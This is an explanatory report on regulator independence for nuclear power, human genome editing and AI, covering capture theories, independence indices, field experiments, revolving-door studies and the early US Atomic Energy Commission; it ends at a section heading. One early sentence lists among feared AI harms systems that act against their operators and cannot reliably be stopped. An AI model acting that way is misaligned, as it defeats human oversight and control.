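# Regulator independence and the control of nuclear technology, human genome editing and AI

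## What does it mean for a regulator to be independent?

Regulator independence is the freedom of a public body to make decisions about an activity without taking direction from the people who profit from it, the people who run it or politicians whose careers depend on it. In practice, independence depends on who can refuse to allow a new reactor, an embryo experiment or the release of an AI system, and on what happens to them if they refuse. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has five commissioners, can refuse to license a reactor, and Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority can refuse to license research on embryos. The company that built a new AI model generally decides whether to release it, so the person best placed to refuse is often one of its employees.

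### The technologies and the people who work on them

A nuclear reactor splits the atoms of a heavy element, usually uranium, in a controlled chain reaction, and the heat makes steam to generate electricity. A bomb releases the same kind of energy all at once. Reactors and bombs share materials and equipment. Most power reactors need uranium with 3 to 5 percent of the isotope uranium-235, and the plants that enrich it to that level can also enrich it to the roughly 90 percent suitable for a weapon. Reactors also produce plutonium, the other bomb material. Governments built the first reactors and bombs in the 1940s, and state programmes still work alongside the public and private utilities that sell nuclear electricity. People fear that an accident will spread radioactive material over a wide area and that a state will divert material to weapons. The inspections and accounting that check for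 diversion are called safeguards.

Genome editing changes the DNA of living cells at a chosen place. In the best-known method, CRISPR, a short strand of RNA guides an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, which the enzyme cuts. The cell then repairs the cut, and the repair disables or rewrites the gene. Somatic editing changes body cells in a patient, with no intended effect on descendants. Heritable editing changes eggs, sperm or embryos, so the change can pass to descendants. University scientists, hospitals, biotechnology companies and fertility clinics have the necessary skills. The enzyme may cut in the wrong place, or the edit may take hold in only some of an embryo's cells. With heritable editing, the people who live with such errors never agreed to the risk. Some critics worry as much that, if editing works, parents may begin to choose traits unrelated to disease.

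The AI systems covered in this report are general-purpose models. Developers train them on very large amounts of text, images and other data, after which they can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable ones. The feared harms include help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and systems that act against their operators' intentions and that nobody can reliably stop. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose files the public has already downloaded.

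Overseers of nuclear technology, genome editing and AI deal with different kinds of parties. A nuclear regulator often oversees its own government, as owner or sponsor of the programme, or a utility with a plant too large to hide. Overseers of genome editing deal with scientists and clinics, whose professional colleagues are also the obvious experts to sit on a review committee. Overseers of AI deal with a few rich private companies that hold much of the knowledge an outsider would need to judge them.

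### What a regulator does, and how to tell whether it works

A control regime is the set of laws, licences, inspections, export rules and shared norms that limit what people may do with a technology. A regulator is a body within that regime with legal power to set rules, license, inspect or punish. Bodies that only test or advise are evaluators or advisers. An evaluator may report frankly that a product is dangerous and still have no power to keep it off the market.

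A regime is strong to the extent that it makes people do what they otherwise would not. The visible signs are refused licences, ordered shutdowns, corrections and discovered violations, though each can be hard to interpret. A regulator that never refuses a licence may be timid, or applicants may know its standards so well that they fix their plans before applying.

Durability is a separate matter. A regime is durable if it keeps its powers through scandals, changes of government and commercial pressure, which can be checked by looking for amended statutes, cut budgets and replaced officials. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni and Thatcher, 2022) examined the durability of European regulators of markets such as energy and communications between 2000 and 2020. It found that national politicians made numerous attempts to take powers back, but the overall reversal was limited.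 The strongest evidence on the cause pointed to European Union law, which the Commission and the Court enforced against national governments. Those agencies lasted partly because of this outside enforcement, so it is risky to attribute an agency's survival to its own design.

### Three kinds of independence

The OECD warns in *Creating a Culture of Independence* that undue influence on a regulator can come from industry, government, politicians or outside interest groups. For dangerous technologies, three kinds of independence matter most. Independence from industry means the regulator is free to decide against the interests of the firms or researchers it oversees. Independence from the programme means it is separate from whichever part of government funds, runs or promotes the technology. Political independence means its decisions and officials are protected from ministers, presidents and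 governing parties.

A nuclear regulator can be independent of industry and still be controlled by a politician. In a hypothetical country, the energy minister has promised ten new reactors and can appoint and dismiss the director of the nuclear agency. The agency accepts no money from the industry, and its inspectors may not own shares in a utility or take a job with one. When an inspector finds cracks in a reactor vessel, the director wants to shut the plant for the winter, but the minister calls to say that it will stay open. The utility gets what it would have asked for without having influenced anyone. If parliament moved the agency under the environment minister, the agency would become independent of the reactor programme, but a politician could still dismiss its director.

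Political independence is also the most openly disputed kind, because elected governments have a fair claim to set policy. Congress and President Donald Trump have both directed the NRC to review reactors faster. Its chair, Ho Nieh, said in June 2026 that the agency was aligned with the administration on speed, that safety was not suffering, and that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026). That position is reasonable for timetables, but the case is harder when a commissioner finds a particular design unsafe while the president is waiting for it.

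### Five channels of dependence

Others can put pressure on a regulator through its mandate, funding, staff and information, and through the appointment and removal of its leaders. The OECD's guidance divides the subject similarly, into role clarity, transparency and accountability, finance, leadership, and staff behaviour (Armiento 2019).

A regulator's mandate is the job the law gives it. A dual mandate legally requires the regulator both to promote a technology and to regulate it, and these duties conflict. A government can also shift a mandate by instruction. In 2026 the NRC proposed an overhaul of its reactor licensing and oversight rules. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the proposal as a step to carry out an executive order directing the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Such an instruction can affect licensing decisions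 without anyone interfering in individual cases, by changing what staff understand licences to be for.

Funding is a less visible way to influence a regulator. In an OECD survey of 48 regulators around the world, 88 percent of those that get their budgets from the executive get them one year at a time, according to Risk&Regulation's *Are regulators the new men in black?*. Ministers can therefore use the budget to put pressure on the regulator every year. Funding the agency through fees from the regulated firms removes that pressure but creates another, because the agency's income then depends on the industry's financial health.

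The movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it oversees is known as the revolving door. Staff bring their habits and loyalties with them, along with knowledge that the regulator may have no other way to get. The prospect of a job in industry also gives officials a reason to think about their next employer. Officials can have similar ties to politics when they come from a ministry or a party and expect to go back.

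A regulator can be weakest in its access to information, even if nobody intends this, because the developer nearly always knows the product better. Its independence therefore depends largely on what it may do when the developer does not provide information. The NRC once rejected a company's reactor design because, the agency said, the company had failed to supply information about possible accidents. An evaluator cannot respond this way if it sees only what a company chooses to show.

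That rejection comes up in NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). An executive of the rejected company stood with Trump in May 2025 as he signed orders to promote nuclear power and rewrite the NRC's safety rules. Three weeks later the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners, in an email that gave no reason. Trump had himself appointed Hanson in 2020, according to the news site NOTUS. The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports that Hanson was the first commissioner to be fired since the agency began work in 1975. A White House spokeswoman told NPR that organisations do better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". This does not establish that Hanson was fired for refusing anything. But an unexplained dismissal may make the remaining commissioners more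 cautious than an explained one, since they cannot tell which decision would get them fired.

Hanson called the dismissal contrary to existing law, which the Supreme Court changed a year later. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on June 29, 2026, it held by six votes to three that Congress may not stop a president from removing at will members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer fraud. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" only if the president can remove them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that Congress had wanted some fields, including nuclear energy, to "operate at a distance from partisan politics", and named the NRC among the agencies now exposed. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports both opinions.

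Strictly speaking, the ruling covers only one agency. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of commissions "likely" now serve at the president's pleasure, except at the Federal Reserve, the central bank, whose exception the Court upheld the same day. The other agencies' statutes still contain the protective wording, but it is unclear how much protection it still gives.

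### Independence on paper and in practice

Political scientists distinguish formal independence, which is the protection written into a statute, from actual, or de facto, independence, which is how freely a body acts in practice. Formal independence is much easier to measure. Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, built what became a standard index from 21 indicators, each scored from 0 to 1.

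| Dimension | Indicators | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Agency head | 6 | A term over eight years, no dismissal, no reappointment |
| Management board | 6 | The same protections for board members |
| Relations with government and parliament | 4 | No duty to report; only a court can overturn decisions |
| Finance and organisation | 4 | Money from outside government; control over staff and budget |
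| Regulatory powers | 1 | The agency alone makes the rules in its sector |

Gilardi scored each dimension as the mean of its indicators and took the mean of the five dimensions as the final score, though he admitted that any way of combining them is arbitrary. Belgium's electricity regulator scored 0.75 and Germany's medicines agency 0.21. If a ministry regulated the sector itself, as with German electricity at the time, the score was zero.

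The index's final score is an average, so it can hide a single serious weakness. A rule that allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.67, and dismissal at will scores 0. Removing that protection from an agency's head and its whole board lowers the final score by less than 0.05. Yet one law professor told Clark and colleagues that after *Slaughter* no legal doctrine stops a president from removing an energy commissioner over any disagreement. The index also gives higher scores for funding from outside government, including fees from regulated firms, because it measures independence from politicians but not from industry.

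Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop object more fundamentally in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* that indices like this one count broader powers as greater independence. A regulator can be fully independent even if it has few powers, and the minister can control one that has many. A study of whether independence makes controls stronger has to measure independence and powers separately, because otherwise its independence score already partly reflects how strong the controls are.

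Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, asked whether formal legal protections predict how independently agencies behave. He compared 16 Western European agencies on signs such as the revolving door, the frequency of contacts and outside influence on decisions, assessing independence from politicians and from regulated firms separately. Formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) plots the agencies' actual independence from politicians, and formal independence accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. Germany's financial regulator was more independent than its statute would suggest, and Sweden's was less so. Older agencies, and those in countries where many parties must agree to any change, tended to have more actual independence from politicians. Agencies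 active in European networks of regulators were more independent of the firms they regulated.

Maggetti also found that an agency's relationships with politicians and with the firms it regulates affect each other. "An agency cannot be a servant of two masters", as Gilardi and Maggetti put it, so one controlled by a politician should be fairly free of the firms. That holds when the politician and the firms want different things, but not in the invented case of the cracked reactor, and it may not hold wherever a government has decided that it needs a technology to succeed.

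Sixteen agencies is a small sample, and a larger study suggests the opposite. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) compared agencies in seven sectors across 17 Western European countries and found that formal independence does matter for actual political independence, along with the rule of law and the number of parties with a veto. It used the turnover of agency heads to measure political independence. One measure was the share of changes of government that were followed by a new agency head within six months. The other was one divided by the average tenure in years, so an agency with four heads in twenty years scores 0.2. These figures are easy to compare across countries, but turnover can also be low because agency heads never oppose ministers.

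These studies covered competition, finance, energy markets, telecoms, medicines, food safety and the environment, but not nuclear safety, embryo research or AI. The most similar sectors they covered are probably food safety and the environment, where Gilardi and Maggetti show that governments grant regulators less formal independence than in finance or telecoms. They wrote that whether either kind of independence improves a regulator's performance was still "a largely unanswered question".

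## Does independence change what regulators do?

Since the 1950s, political scientists and economists have tried to explain regulatory capture, in which a regulator routinely serves the firms it oversees rather than the public. They disagree about how capture happens, and therefore about which kind of independence would prevent it. Most of the experiments and statistical studies on the effects of independence date from after 2000 and concern factories, patents, competition or securities law. Very few concern nuclear power.

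### Theories of capture

Marver Bernstein, an American political scientist, argued in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) that agencies have a life cycle. Public anger at some abuse leads, often after decades of struggle, to a law that creates a commission. The young commission is inexperienced but eager to fight. Then the public loses interest, and the staff come to rely on the firms for information and try to avoid conflict with them. In old age the commission protects the industry's position, until a scandal starts the cycle again. Bernstein distrusted the political independence of US commissions because he thought a commission cut off from the president and Congress has no ally when a powerful industry attacks it, so it accommodates the industry.

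George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation from the start, with no need for a period of decline, and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The industry gives politicians votes and money, and in return gets subsidies, fixed prices or barriers against new competitors. It has more influence than the public because its gains are concentrated. Suppose a rule raises the profits of ten firms by $10 million each and costs 100 million customers $1 each. The firms will hire lobbyists to defend the rule, and hardly any customer will learn that it exists. If Stigler is right, strict rules do not prove that a regulator is independent, since a company that already holds an expensive licence may benefit when newcomers cannot afford one.

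Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, showed in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) why an industry should rarely get everything it wants. In his model a politician sets a price P so as to win the most support, M. Support falls as the price rises, but it grows with the industry's profit π, because the industry repays the favour. The politician's best price satisfies

−∂M/∂P = (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dP)

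The left side is the support lost among customers when the price rises slightly, and the right side is the support gained from the industry. Profit peaks at the monopoly price, so dπ/dP is zero there. A small cut from that price costs the industry almost nothing and still pleases customers, so the politician sets the price below the monopoly level. Customers see prices on every bill, but they notice the risk of a reactor accident mainly after one has happened. Peltzman's reasoning therefore suggests that safety regulators will lean towards the industry in quiet years and towards the public after a disaster.

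In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole focused on information rather than prices. In their model, a firm knows its own costs but Congress does not, so Congress employs an agency to find out. The agency sometimes obtains proof that the costs are low. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide it and report finding nothing. When it does, the firm earns more, because Congress has to set terms that a high-cost firm would still accept.

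If the agency's silence is worth S to the firm, and the firm spends 1 + λ dollars to deliver each dollar's worth of favours, it can offer the agency at most S/(1 + λ). Congress can get the agency to report by paying it at least that much. If S is $10 million and λ is 1, the reward would be $5 million for a single report, far more than governments pay inspectors. Changing the rules so that the firm gains less from the secret is often cheaper for Congress. Safety regulators face the same problem when they know about cracks that an operator has not reported or test results that a developer has not published.

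In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed including a public-interest group in dealings between regulators and firms, an arrangement they called tripartism. They accepted that regulators and firms often do better by cooperating than by fighting over every violation, but the repeated, friendly contact that makes cooperation possible also makes capture possible. Under tripartism, the law gives the group access to all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the firm, and the same right to sue or prosecute as the regulator. A firm would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. The group could also be captured, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to compete for the seat. Tripartism is easier to apply to factory emissions than to uranium enrichment, because the state cannot share information with an outside group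 if it would help someone build a bomb.

Capture had become an easy accusation to make by 2014, when Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a standard of proof for it in their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. The accuser should say what the public interest required, in terms that others can challenge, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. A lax rule is not enough, because a regulator may be short of money or honestly mistaken. Carpenter and Moss also distinguished weak capture, where regulation still does some good, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new system. Some of the studies described below found that officials' decisions favoured particular firms, but that alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard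 of proof.

### A model of closeness and distance

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency first has to find the proof and then has to choose to report it. A simple model of inspection can separate these two steps. A firm complies with a safety rule if

p × d × F ≥ C

where p is the chance of an inspection, d is the chance that the inspector finds and reports a violation, F is the penalty and C is the cost of compliance. The left side is the average penalty that the firm can expect if it breaks the rule. The chance d is itself a product, k × r. Knowledge, k, is the chance that the inspector recognises the violation, and willingness, r, is the chance that an inspector who has recognised it reports it.

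The table compares three imaginary inspectors, with p at 0.5, F at 10 and C at 2.

| Inspector | k | r | d | Expected penalty | Does the firm comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded in the firm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.8 | No |
| Distant | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2.25 | Yes |
| Distant and ignorant | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.315 | About 1.6 | No |

The embedded inspector recognises nearly every violation but reports too few of them to deter the firm. The distant inspector recognises only half but reports almost all of those, which is enough to deter it. Independence stops improving compliance if it reduces the inspector's knowledge too far. With these numbers, the firm complies only when knowledge times willingness to report (k × r) is at least 0.4, so an inspector with a willingness of 0.9 needs a knowledge of at least 0.44.

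In this example, higher penalties or more frequent inspections can take the place of independence. If the penalty rises from 10 to 12, even the embedded inspector deters the firm, with an expected penalty of 2.16. But penalties are limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and a fine on a state programme may only move money from one government account to another. If the cost of compliance, C, doubles to 4, k × r has to reach 0.8, and an inspector who scores 0.9 on one and 0.8 on the other falls short. When safety is very expensive, as it may be if it means closing a reactor or delaying a product, the regulator needs both knowledge and willingness.

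The model treats knowledge and willingness as separate, but in practice they affect each other. A firm may show less to an inspector who reports everything. A government can also improve inspectors' knowledge by training them or giving them the power to demand documents, so distant inspectors need not be ignorant. Carrigan and Poole (2015) argue that independence from politicians encourages a regulator's staff to develop deeper expertise, though they list capture and weaker public accountability among the possible drawbacks. The model also assumes that somebody could recognise the violation. If a hazard is new to both the firm and the inspector, k is close to zero for everyone and the choice of inspector makes little difference.

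### Two experiments in Gujarat

The best evidence on independence from industry comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons a year and reports to the state pollution board. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a full audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

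For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to change these arrangements for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. A lottery assigned each of these factories an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

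The repeat measurements showed that audits were often false where factories still hired their own auditors. At those factories, 93 percent of audits reported soot and dust from the boiler chimney within the legal limit, but 59 percent of the repeat readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

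The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more pollution at factories in the reformed group, so the result does not depend on better auditors having joined the scheme. Average pollution from those factories fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the biggest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the board. In the year before the study, the board had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories.

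Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package, so they could not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, rechecking and bonuses. In the model's terms, the package raised willingness, because honest auditors no longer lost clients. It probably also raised knowledge, because the fee now covered the cost of taking samples.

The Gujarat experiment is relevant to dangerous technologies because it shows that people can report very differently when the firm they check no longer chooses and pays them. Some researchers propose the same protections for auditors of AI systems. But nobody can check an estimate of the chance of a meltdown the way a second team can check a factory's chimney, by measuring it again ten days later. A wrong estimate may have no visible effect for decades. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign by lottery, while a new reactor design or AI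 model may have only a handful of qualified reviewers, many of whom have worked for its developer.

A second experiment with the same pollution board shows the value of the regulator's own knowledge. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the board chose which plants to visit, half of them got less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could get ten. Using a model fitted to the experiment, they estimated that visits chosen by the board cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

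Random inspection is the most impartial kind, because neither a factory nor a politician can influence which plants are chosen, but in Gujarat it wasted many visits on plants with little to find. The board's information was still poor, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. The result probably applies to sites that inspectors visit often enough to learn which ones break the rules. It is less relevant to a first-of-a-kind reactor or a new AI model, which has no record of past violations.

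### Independence from politicians

No one has randomly assigned political independence to regulators, so researchers compare countries. In *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making*, Koop and Hanretty (2018) compared competition authorities, which investigate cartels and mergers, in 30 OECD countries between 2005 and 2014. They measured formal independence with 18 questions about each authority's statute, such as how long its head serves and on what grounds board members can be dismissed. They scored powers separately so that a broad mandate would not count as independence. When a country reformed its authority, they counted it as a new regulator, which gave them 46 regulators and 315 yearly observations.

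Koop and Hanretty measured the quality of the authorities' work using star ratings from the *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication. An authority with average scores on everything had a 20 percent chance of four stars or more. Moving its formal independence into the top fifth raised the chance to just over 40 percent. Greater powers had a similar effect, and both effects were larger than that of adding 100 staff. Duties to report to politicians were associated with lower ratings in most versions of the analysis. They think the paperwork of routine annual plans and reports may be the reason.

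Not every authority follows the pattern. Germany's Federal Cartel Office had one of the lower independence scores but rose from four stars to five. Mexico's authority had the highest independence score in the study after a 2013 reform, yet it stayed at three stars. The US Federal Trade Commission scored high on both independence and stars, but its independence score reflects protections against dismissal that the Supreme Court removed in 2026.

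The ratings are an imperfect measure of quality. They rely partly on a survey of lawyers and economists who deal with the authorities, and only about one in seven of those invited replied. Authorities also get credit for pursuing politically sensitive cases, such as those against former state companies, so the ratings may partly reward independence itself. Countries that grant independence may also differ in other ways, although the analysis accounted for each government's general effectiveness.

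Koop and Hanretty measured only independence from politicians. Their index gives a higher score to an authority funded by government than to one funded by industry fees, the reverse of Gilardi's scoring. They also warn that capture is much more likely at a regulator that oversees a single industry, as nuclear regulators do. A competition authority deals with the whole economy, so few firms appear before it year after year. The study makes it plausible that protection from ministers helps nuclear inspectors work more carefully, but it does not show that such protection prevents accidents.

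Bank supervision is a closer comparison, because bank failures are rare, can spread and often surprise the supervisor. In *Making regulatory agencies independent is not always a recipe for better decision-making*, Jordana and Rosas (2014) studied banking regulators in 81 countries and found that the benefits of independence depended largely on each country's political context. A country that copies another's statute may therefore not get the same results.

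### Political spending and nuclear inspections

The most direct evidence from a dangerous technology concerns the NRC. In *Flexing Muscle*, Gordon and Hafer (2005) studied inspections at 63 privately operated US nuclear plants and the political spending of the companies that owned them. They argued that a company spends heavily on politics partly to show its regulator that it has the means and the will to take a dispute to Congress. In their account, penalizing the company then risks a damaging political fight for the agency, so the agency inspects less, and the company can get away with complying less.

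The inspection records matched that prediction. Plants whose owners were big political donors complied less than other plants, and the NRC monitored them less. The evidence was weaker for a second prediction, that companies with publicly visible problems reduce their political spending. On this account, political influence can reach inspectors without a bribe or a phone call from a politician, even when commissioners are legally protected from dismissal, as they still were at the time.

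Gordon and Hafer could not assign political spending at random, and utilities that spend heavily may differ from the rest in size or in the condition of their plants. They also studied compliance with rules rather than reactor accidents, which are too rare for a similar comparison. A plant that breaks many minor rules may be safer than one that breaks a single important rule.

Inspection records also contain only the violations that inspectors found. Suppose one plant has ten violations and an inspector who finds 30 percent of them, while another has four and an inspector who finds them all. The records will show three violations at the first plant and four at the second, so the safer plant will look worse. In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Feinstein (1989) used more than 1,000 NRC inspections to model violations and their detection separately, so he could study differences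 in detection rates as well as differences between plants. His approach helps with violations that some inspectors find and others miss, but it cannot reveal a hazard that no inspector would recognise.

### The revolving door

A regulator who hopes to work for industry can impress a future employer by going easy on the firm or by becoming a feared expert whose knowledge the firm will want. The first strategy would weaken enforcement and the second would strengthen it, and researchers have found evidence for both.

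In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) examined more than a million applications to the US Patent and Trademark Office. Many of its examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file patents for inventors. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. Their grant rates were also 6.2 to 11 percent higher for other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, perhaps because they wanted to please any nearby firm that might offer them a job.

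Tabakovic and Wollmann gave several reasons to doubt that the examiners simply liked certain firms or received better applications from them. Within a technical field, the office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random, and they could compare the same examiner's decisions on different firms. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to find work, while those who stayed at the office were not. The favoured patents also seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often.

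Tabakovic and Wollmann found no evidence of explicit deals, but an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern. Supervisors mostly approved patent examiners' decisions without much review, so one junior examiner could decide a case. Many more people review a reactor licence, which gives a single reviewer less room to do a favour. But a patent examiner can choose among many law firms, whereas a specialist in reactor safety or advanced AI may find that nearly every private employer in the field is a company the regulator oversees or one that hopes to operate under its oversight.

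In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases over false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent had left for private law firms. In cases with monetary damages, those who left had won more while at the SEC than their colleagues had.

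The difference was clearest among lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for specialisation in this work, rather than one in the middle of the range, was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood that the SEC charged the chief executive personally. But some results were weaker for lawyers based in Washington and for those who joined firms with many former SEC staff, which fits the idea that colleagues do each other favours.

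deHaan and colleagues could examine only cases that the SEC had brought. If a lawyer did a future employer a favour by dropping an investigation, it would not appear in their data, and the SEC does not publish the names of those it investigates without charging. This gap is especially serious for dangerous technologies, where the important decision may be not to ask a question. Able lawyers may also both win more and get better jobs, although the result survived attempts to allow for ability.

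The findings about patents and securities may differ because of who does the hiring. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC is needed more when the SEC is tough, and it has good reason to recruit a prosecutor who knows how to win. A law firm that applies for patents benefits directly from a lenient examiner. Nuclear utilities and AI companies are more like the patent firms, because they pay for the changes that a strict official demands. If so, the SEC study offers little reassurance about inspectors who go to work for the operators they inspected, though it may apply to those who become consultants or defence lawyers.

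Other studies are similarly divided. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judge the research on SEC staff inconclusive. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that earlier studies of bank examiners tended not to find capture. In *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2024) suggest that senior regulators use active enforcement to show their competence to future employers.

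ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) suggests the opposite, using a much larger sample: the records of 22 million US federal employees over two decades. Restrictions on later jobs apply to employees paid above a threshold, and an unusual number earned just below it, apparently to stay free to take those jobs. The regulators in this group pursued fewer enforcement actions and reduced the cost of complying with many rules. They may have been less strict to begin with, but the pattern extends well beyond one agency.

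Former officials can also help firms after leaving a regulator. When the SEC questions a company's financial filing, the company may have to amend it. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) found that companies using former SEC lawyers had about 32 percent lower odds of making an amendment. The effect came mainly from lawyers who had left recently and still knew people at the agency. Some of them may have written better answers, which would be harmless. But if a nuclear or AI company avoided a correction through friendship with its regulator, a fault in its reactor or model could remain.

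The evidence on people who move from industry into a regulator is thinner. deHaan and colleagues had career histories for a smaller group of SEC lawyers and found no systematic difference between those who had come from private law firms and the rest. But a 2026 study by Kubic, Silva and Toynbee found a bias among SEC reviewers with industry backgrounds. The bias faded as they gained several years of experience at the agency, according to the Texas McCombs business school's *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*. Rules that keep new officials off matters involving their old employers typically last one or two years, but the researchers think loyalties can last longer and extend to firms with only an indirect connection. A new AI regulator would have to hire much of its technical staff from the industry at once, so these recruits would have few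 long-serving colleagues to learn different habits from.

Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that banning such moves could discourage talented people from joining an agency and would remove the hope of a better job, which may make officials work harder. In the model's terms, a ban raises willingness but may lower knowledge. Higher public salaries could reduce that loss, although deHaan and colleagues note that the SEC would need more money to match what law firms pay.

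Recent research suggests that the rules should differ between agencies. For *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Asaf Eckstein, Ziv Granov and Ariel Shillo studied the careers of 6,430 directors and senior executives at the large US companies in the S&P 500 index. Of these, 495 had worked in government, including 83 in the military, 65 at the Federal Reserve and 15 at the Department of Energy. Only 128 of the 495 had stayed in the sector where they had worked as officials. More than a third of the former officials had joined their company within two years of leaving government. The study did not test whether any of them had made different decisions while in office. It also left out inspectors who take less senior jobs and companies outside the index, which then included OpenAI and Anthropic.

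By September, the Revolving Door Project (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence, had counted more than 100 former senior Biden administration officials who had gone to companies in the AI industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The count cannot show whether the prospect of these jobs made any of them more lenient in office. None of them could have refused an AI company a licence to release a model, because the United States did not require one.

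## What happened when one US agency promoted and regulated nuclear power?

From 1954 to 1975, the five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a legal duty to build up a nuclear power industry, and they also decided whether each of its reactors was safe enough to build and run. They ran the programme they regulated, so they were not independent of it. Historians have read the commission's internal papers, which often show what the commissioners knew when they made a decision and why they made it.

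### Three jobs for one agency

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, mainly to make nuclear weapons. The Act gave the government a near-monopoly of nuclear technology and barred private companies from using it commercially. That same year, the United States proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants, but the proposal failed.

By 1954, officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in civilian nuclear power and gain prestige and allies as a result. That year, Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act, which opened the technology to private companies and directed the AEC to "encourage widespread participation" in its peaceful uses. The AEC also had to write rules to protect the public from radiation. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes the agency's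 three jobs as weapons, promotion and safety. Weapons and promotion took most of its attention and money, according to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992). Walker and Wellock were both historians at the NRC, which inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, so they may have some sympathy with that staff. But Walker states that the NRC placed no restrictions on him, and both historians often judge the AEC harshly.

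Electricity companies were slow to respond to the new law because reactors cost more than coal plants and nobody could rule out a disastrous accident. The AEC offered companies research in its own laboratories and, for seven years, waived its charges for the use of government-owned fuel. Its overseers in Congress, the 18 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, added to the pressure to promote nuclear power because they wanted faster progress. In 1956 the committee's Democrats backed a bill ordering the AEC to build six pilot plants itself, but the bill narrowly failed.

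The commissioners knew that one bad accident could ruin the industry, but they worried more about strict rules. In 1955 Willard Libby, one of the five commissioners, said the great danger was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

The AEC licensed reactors in two steps. To get a construction permit, a company first had to give "reasonable assurance" that it could build and run the plant at the chosen site without undue risk. After building the plant, it applied for an operating licence. The AEC's staff reviewed each application, and so did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts. The panel could only advise, and the commissioners made the final decision.

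### A reactor on Lake Erie

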